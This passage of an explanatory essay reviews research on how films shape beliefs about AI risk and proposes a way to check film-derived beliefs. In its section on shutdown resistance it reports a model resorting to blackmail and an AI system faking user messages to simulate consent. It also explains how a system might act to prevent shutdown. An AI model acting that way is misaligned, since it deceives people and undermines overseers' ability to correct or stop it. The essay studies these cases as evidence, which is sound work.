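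Anecdotes like these probably make films seem more influential than they are. People are more likely to retell a story about a president changing policy after watching a film than one about a working group revising a directive from 1977. Counting only the famous cases is misleading in the same way as judging science fiction only by the predictions that came true. Reagan watched films on most of his weekends at Camp David, and almost none of them had a recorded effect on policy.

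### Film references in the campaign against killer robots

For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Charli Carpenter interviewed leaders of the international campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons and observed its main events. She did this because scholars often claimed that popular culture affects world politics but rarely tested the claim by watching politics happen. Observing people at work has an advantage over asking them to remember what influenced them, because an observer can record when they bring up a film and what they use it for.

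The campaign embraced the comparison in some of its own material. Its coordinator, Mary Wareham, published an article in 2014 titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and another titled "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Journalists did the same. The Wall Street Journal headlined a report on the May 2014 United Nations talks "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots". The Pentagon's 2012 policy on these weapons had a drier title, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems".

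These choices are better evidence about the speakers' audiences than about their beliefs. A campaigner has to interest reporters, while a defence official wants a weapon to sound like ordinary equipment. Either could have formed an opinion of the weapons from legal and military arguments and chosen the vocabulary afterwards. The vocabulary may also matter less than both sides suppose, since Young and Carpenter later found that the phrase "killer robots" had no significant effect on public opposition to the weapons.

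Interviews and observation can't show how the campaign would have developed without *The Terminator*. Diplomats might have ignored the issue, or they might have taken it up sooner because it didn't sound like a film. Researchers could learn more by recording the same officials' reasons before and after a film reference enters the discussion. If a delegate's stated reasons stayed the same and only her language changed, the film was probably serving as shorthand. If she began to worry about machines turning on their commanders and stopped asking who would be legally responsible for a mistaken strike, it would be more plausible that the film had changed her reasoning.

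## What reduces the influence of fiction

An obvious way to try to reduce the influence of films on people's views of AI is to remind them that films are invented. Psychologists have tested such reminders and several alternatives, mostly by checking whether people still repeat false facts that the researchers planted in a story.

### Easier stories, more time and red ink

In *Learning errors from fiction*, the psychologists Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio found that general warnings about errors in fiction did not help students avoid relying on them. They then tried making the stories easier, thinking that readers of a simpler text might have more attention to spare for spotting mistakes. They warned all the students and gave them stories written at either a sixth-grade or a twelfth-grade reading level. The easier stories didn't reduce students' reliance on the errors.

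Giving people more time with a story doesn't help either. *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* (Rapp, Hinze and colleagues, 2013) lists slower presentation and rereading among the methods that have failed. Slowing a story down led people to repeat more of its errors.

Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, made checking a story for errors easier still by printing some of the phrases that needed checking in red, so that readers only had to decide whether each one was correct. Readers were more likely to repeat an error printed in red, even when it contradicted a well-known fact. The red print probably made the phrases more memorable without prompting readers to reject them. *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility* reports a similar problem with misleading summaries of an event. Emphasising details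 in the summary raised the rate at which people repeated misleading details from 23 to 33 percent.

In *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors*, people who read the correct answers a few minutes before a story repeated fewer of its errors. Recalling the same answers from memory gave no protection, possibly because doing so makes it easier to take in a wrong version soon afterwards. A teacher showing a film would therefore do better to hand out a fact sheet first than to give a quiz.

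### Marking the errors

Marsh and Fazio had more success when they asked readers to press a key each time they noticed an error. Readers then repeated fewer errors, but according to Dreyer (2013), in *Research Bulletin*, they still repeated about 5 percent of the errors they had noticed.

Rapp and colleagues tested a more demanding version with "The Kidnapping", a story used in several persuasion experiments. The copies they used contained true or false claims about 16 everyday subjects, such as whether seat belts save lives. After reading it, 28 students judged whether statements about these subjects were true. They got 29 percent wrong after reading a false claim and 15 percent wrong after a true one. Another 28 students, who read an unrelated detective story, got 14 percent wrong. The false claims roughly doubled the error rate, while the true claims made little difference, probably because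 most students already believed them.

The researchers then gave 28 new students pencils and asked them to correct any mistakes they found as they read. These students got 18 percent wrong after false claims and 14 percent wrong after true ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

In a final experiment, researchers randomly assigned 96 students to read the story, to highlight its errors or to correct them. They had also removed the characters' arguments for their claims.

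| What the students did | Wrong judgments after false claims | Wrong judgments after true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Only read | 19.5% | 9.4% |
| Highlighted errors | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Corrected errors | 8.6% | 10.2% |

Students who corrected the story took about 24 minutes, while those who only read it took about 20. The benefit of correcting it remained when the researchers adjusted for reading time.

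Rapp's students who highlighted errors did better than those who only read, but the red print in Eslick's experiment made people do worse. This is probably because Rapp's students had to decide that a claim was wrong before highlighting it, while Eslick's readers could look at a red phrase without deciding anything.

Students caught about two-thirds of the errors, and checking helped only with those. They later misjudged 2 to 4 percent of statements about errors they had marked and 23 to 27 percent of statements about errors they had missed. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of marking, because students were more likely to catch errors in subjects they knew well and would probably have done better on those questions anyway. The random assignment in the table is a fairer test.

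The same method has worked less well for films. In two experiments, Umanath, Butler and Marsh (*Using popular films to enhance classroom learning*, 2012) asked some viewers to look for historical errors in film clips. This didn't reduce the number of errors they learned, and they sometimes repeated errors they had correctly spotted. Telling viewers what the errors were reduced the problem substantially. Rapp's students may have done better because nearly everyone already knows that seat belts save lives, while the film viewers had only just read the correct history. A film also keeps moving, so viewers have less time to work out what is wrong with a scene.

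Checking whether statements are true can have drawbacks even when people learn the right answers immediately. In *Are you sure?*, Arcos, Hausman and Storm (2023) asked people to guess whether statements about history were true and then told them the answers. Guessing improved memory for the true statements in only one of three experiments. It also took longer than studying alone and made people more likely to believe the false statements later.

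### Warnings about a particular error

The film *U-571* shows Americans planning to capture an Enigma cipher machine from a German submarine. In reality, the British navy captured enough Enigma material to break the German naval code. Before showing the film, a teacher could tell students that it contains mistakes, or tell them about this specific mistake.

Andrew Butler and his colleagues compared specific and general warnings in *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning* (2009). Students read accurate passages about history and watched five-minute clips from films on the same subjects. Each clip contained one fact that matched the passage and one error that contradicted it. Before the clips, students got a warning about the specific error, a general warning or no warning. They took a test on the passages a week later.

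The clips improved students' memory for the matching facts by about 50 percent. But when a clip contradicted the passage, students gave the film's version as much as half the time, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Historical movies help students learn*. A general warning didn't prevent this. Butler said in the university's announcement that the specific warning "completely negated" the effect, but according to the paper's abstract, the warning substantially reduced it.

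*Movies like Elizabeth I can help students learn history* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a follow-up with 54 more students. Those who repeated a film's error were often confident that they were right, and some thought they had read it in the accurate passage, which is a failure of source monitoring.

Specific warnings can also work after people have been exposed to false information. Higham and colleagues (2017) gave people misinformation about an event and later warned them about it. A general warning that some of what they had heard was false didn't eliminate the misinformation's effect, but identifying the affected test questions did. Specific warnings might therefore help even people who saw *The Terminator* decades ago, but they are unlikely to be told which of their beliefs the film affected.

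### Why a general caution isn't enough

Readers who know only that a story contains mistakes would have to question every sentence to find them, and people don't usually read that way. *More than true or false* explains that readers often judge truth by intuition, relying on how easy a claim is to process, how often claims are true in general, and whether the claim fits what they already have in mind. A plausible error can seem true on all three grounds.

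Rapp and colleagues suggest that a reader who corrects a particular error may store the correction along with it, so that she recalls both when asked about it later. A general warning isn't tied to any particular error, so she has to remember it at the right moment and work out which of her beliefs it applies to.

People often fail to discount a belief that came from fiction, even when they remember the source. Marsh and Yang cite research showing that misinformation affects eyewitnesses less when they have to say where each piece of information came from. Asking "where did I get this?" about a specific belief should therefore work better than resolving in general to be careful about films.

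A general caution about fiction could also do harm. Someone who distrusts every claim about AI that reminds her of a film will reject sound warnings as well as silly ones, replacing one distortion with another, absurdity bias.

### What could work for AI

Specific warnings should reduce fiction's influence on some beliefs about AI. Before showing *The Terminator*, a teacher could explain that an AI system doesn't need to become self-aware or hate anyone to cause harm. But a teacher can't tell students the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there is no established figure.

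Using a real AI system might reduce people's reliance on films. The Budapest students who had used ChatGPT relied on films less, but the interviews couldn't show that using it was the reason. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from April 2023, when many people had little or no experience of chatbots. Some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model.

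The conversation made people less afraid of the chatbot and more realistic about what it could do. They also became less afraid of AI in familiar uses such as medicine. But their fears about more abstract or speculative uses didn't change, and neither did their hopes for what AI could do for society.

A few minutes of conversation with GPT-3.5 provide very little evidence about whether a much more capable system could escape human control, so the conversation did not fail by leaving people's fear of a takeover unchanged. Removing that fear might have distorted their judgment in a new way.

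Another proposal is to stop illustrating news about AI with robots. Maggie Mustaklem, a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, compares the practice to putting a photo of a pear above an article about apples. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, she recommends pictures that fit the particular technology and praises Better Images of AI, which commissions artists and makes their work free to use. She also found that none of its pictures suited a healthcare client of hers, so replacing robots throughout the news would take a much larger collection.

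More accurate pictures are a good idea even if they don't change anyone's opinion of AI, and they probably won't change many, since images of Skynet and Ultron had no significant effect on their own in Bingaman's experiment. Pictures may subtly affect whether people believe a claim, however. Marsh and Yang describe a study in which people were more likely to believe that macadamia nuts are related to peaches if they saw a photo of macadamia nuts, which provided no evidence for the claim. A picture of a robot might similarly make a claim about a robot uprising feel truer. But unrelated photos didn't have this effect, so a picture of a robot above an article on language models may confuse readers more than it persuades them.

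Replacement pictures can mislead too. A photo of someone typing at a laptop accurately shows how most people use a chatbot, but it could make an article about AI and biological weapons seem less serious than it is.

### An evening at Harvard

People can also hear the arguments about AI risk directly. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended an event at Harvard on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed the arguments for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. Kestin raised objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience then asked questions.

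*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent.

The rise in the median overstates the change. People chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares calculated with the midpoint of each, so a few people moving from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range could raise the median by 20 points. The mean rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

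Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. People who haven't thought much about AI risk may therefore be fairly willing to revise their first estimates, whether these came from films or elsewhere.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction and was already very worried. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent, though their question didn't ask them to assume that development would continue unimpeded. The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of answering the same question twice or feeling pressure to agree with the speaker. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and they may have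 been less impressed by the talk.

Participants also became more confident, and those who raised their estimates tended to gain more confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as evidence that people were genuinely updating their beliefs. That may be right, but a persuasive film could also make people more worried and more certain.

The event wasn't designed to correct for fiction, and a higher estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. The discussion may have corrected newcomers who dismissed the risk as silly because of films, but it may have worsened the error of any whom films had already made too afraid. The survey had no question about where people's first estimates came from, so its results can't distinguish these cases.

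### Checking one belief

The laboratory findings suggest a procedure for checking a belief that resembles a film plot, such as the belief that "the machine will resist being switched off", as Skynet does in *Terminator 2*. The procedure goes beyond those findings, and nobody has tested whether it improves estimates of AI risk.

She first removes the details that come from the Terminator films, including Skynet, its robots, its nuclear missiles and the moment when it becomes self-aware. The plainer claim that remains is that an AI system working on a task will sometimes act to stop people from shutting it down.

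Someone who expects an AI system to resist shutdown after seeing it in a film can test that belief by explaining how it would happen. The mechanism is instrumental, since avoiding shutdown could help the system finish its task. The system would have to pursue a goal over several steps, recognise that a shutdown would interfere, and have some way of preventing it. Its training must also have failed to make it put its operators' wishes first. If the person can't explain how the event would happen, the film may have been their only reason for expecting it.

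Next she lists the evidence on both sides. She should look it up, because recalling facts from memory gave readers no protection against errors in stories. Her evidence in favour might include these cases:

- One model resorted to blackmail, in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares cite.
- In 2026 an AI system inserted fake user messages into its own conversation to simulate consent.

The faked consent deserves less weight because bypassing a human check is different from resisting shutdown. She would also want to know whether the blackmail was an attempt to avoid shutdown and how artificial the situation was.

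Her evidence against might include these points:

- People routinely shut AI systems down without any trouble.
- Barnett and colleagues argue that language models have become more controllable as developers found and fixed problems.

*The Terminator* is not evidence for or against the claim that AI systems will resist being shut down. Routine shutdowns are good evidence about ordinary use today but weaker evidence about more capable systems with more freedom to act. The most informative evidence for either side would come from tests in which researchers try to stop a system in the middle of a task.

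She makes an estimate only then, because anchoring could pull her final answer towards a number picked at the start. She should also separate trying from succeeding, since Skynet does both. To use invented numbers, suppose she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a widely used system will try to prevent a shutdown in the next five years, and a 10 percent chance that, if one tries, it will keep running for at least a day. Her estimate that both will happen is then 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 percent. Someone who pictures the film could easily answer 60 percent to both questions.

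The procedure could also mislead her, because thinking hard about a mechanism may make the event seem more likely just by making it easier to imagine. To counter this, she could spend equal time explaining how developers might train a system to accept shutdown. She might also list only the evidence that suits her, so it would help if someone who disagrees with her wrote one of the lists.

### The missing experiment

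No published experiment seems to have tested a way to remove fiction's influence on people's estimates of AI risk. The closest is probably *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts. These were an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell about the difficulty of giving AI the right goals, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, Bill Joy's warning about several technologies, and, as a baseline, a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. The experiment can compare how different arguments affect experts, but it doesn't test whether people can disregard a film.

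A trial of the checking procedure could adapt the design of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), which surveyed people's views on AI before and after giving them randomly assigned briefing packets that did or didn't describe AI in human terms. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch either a film about a hostile AI or an unrelated film. They could then randomly assign half of each audience to use the checking procedure and give the other half only a general reminder that films are invented.

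This design wouldn't require anyone to know the true risk. As long as the film contains no real evidence or new argument about AI, the two audiences should give the same average estimate. Any gap between them measures the film's influence, and a successful procedure would shrink it. Suppose that, with only a reminder, the average estimate was 30 percent in the AI film's audience and 22 percent in the other. If the procedure brought those averages to 25 and 24 percent, it would have reduced the film's influence from 8 points to 1. The same comparison would detect the influence of a film that made people dismiss the risk, since the gap would be in the other direction.

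The trial would have to be fairly large. If the film's effect were about 0.35 (Cohen's d), roughly what a meta-analysis found for the effect of stories on beliefs, and the procedure removed it completely, the trial would need about 256 people in each of the four groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. If the procedure removed only half the effect, it would need about 1,000 in each group.

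Researchers should give a neutral summary of the evidence to half of the people using the procedure and half of those receiving the reminder. Otherwise, the procedure might appear to work only because it led people to learn more about AI. Researchers should also ask separately about misuse, systems that pursue the wrong goal, and hostile machines, since a film could change which of these people worry about without changing how much they worry overall. They should ask again at least two weeks later, because a correction may wear off before the memory of the film does.

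A chatbot could guide each person through the procedure. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) tested a similar approach, using personalised AI conversations to correct misconceptions about education. People who were more familiar with AI reduced their misconceptions less, after the researchers adjusted for the type of intervention. Trust in AI also differed between the groups, but the researchers measured it only afterwards, so the interventions may have changed it. A trial about AI risk should measure trust and familiarity at the start. It should also give some participants the procedure on paper, because a pleasant conversation with a chatbot could change how people feel about AI whether or not it helps them set the film aside.
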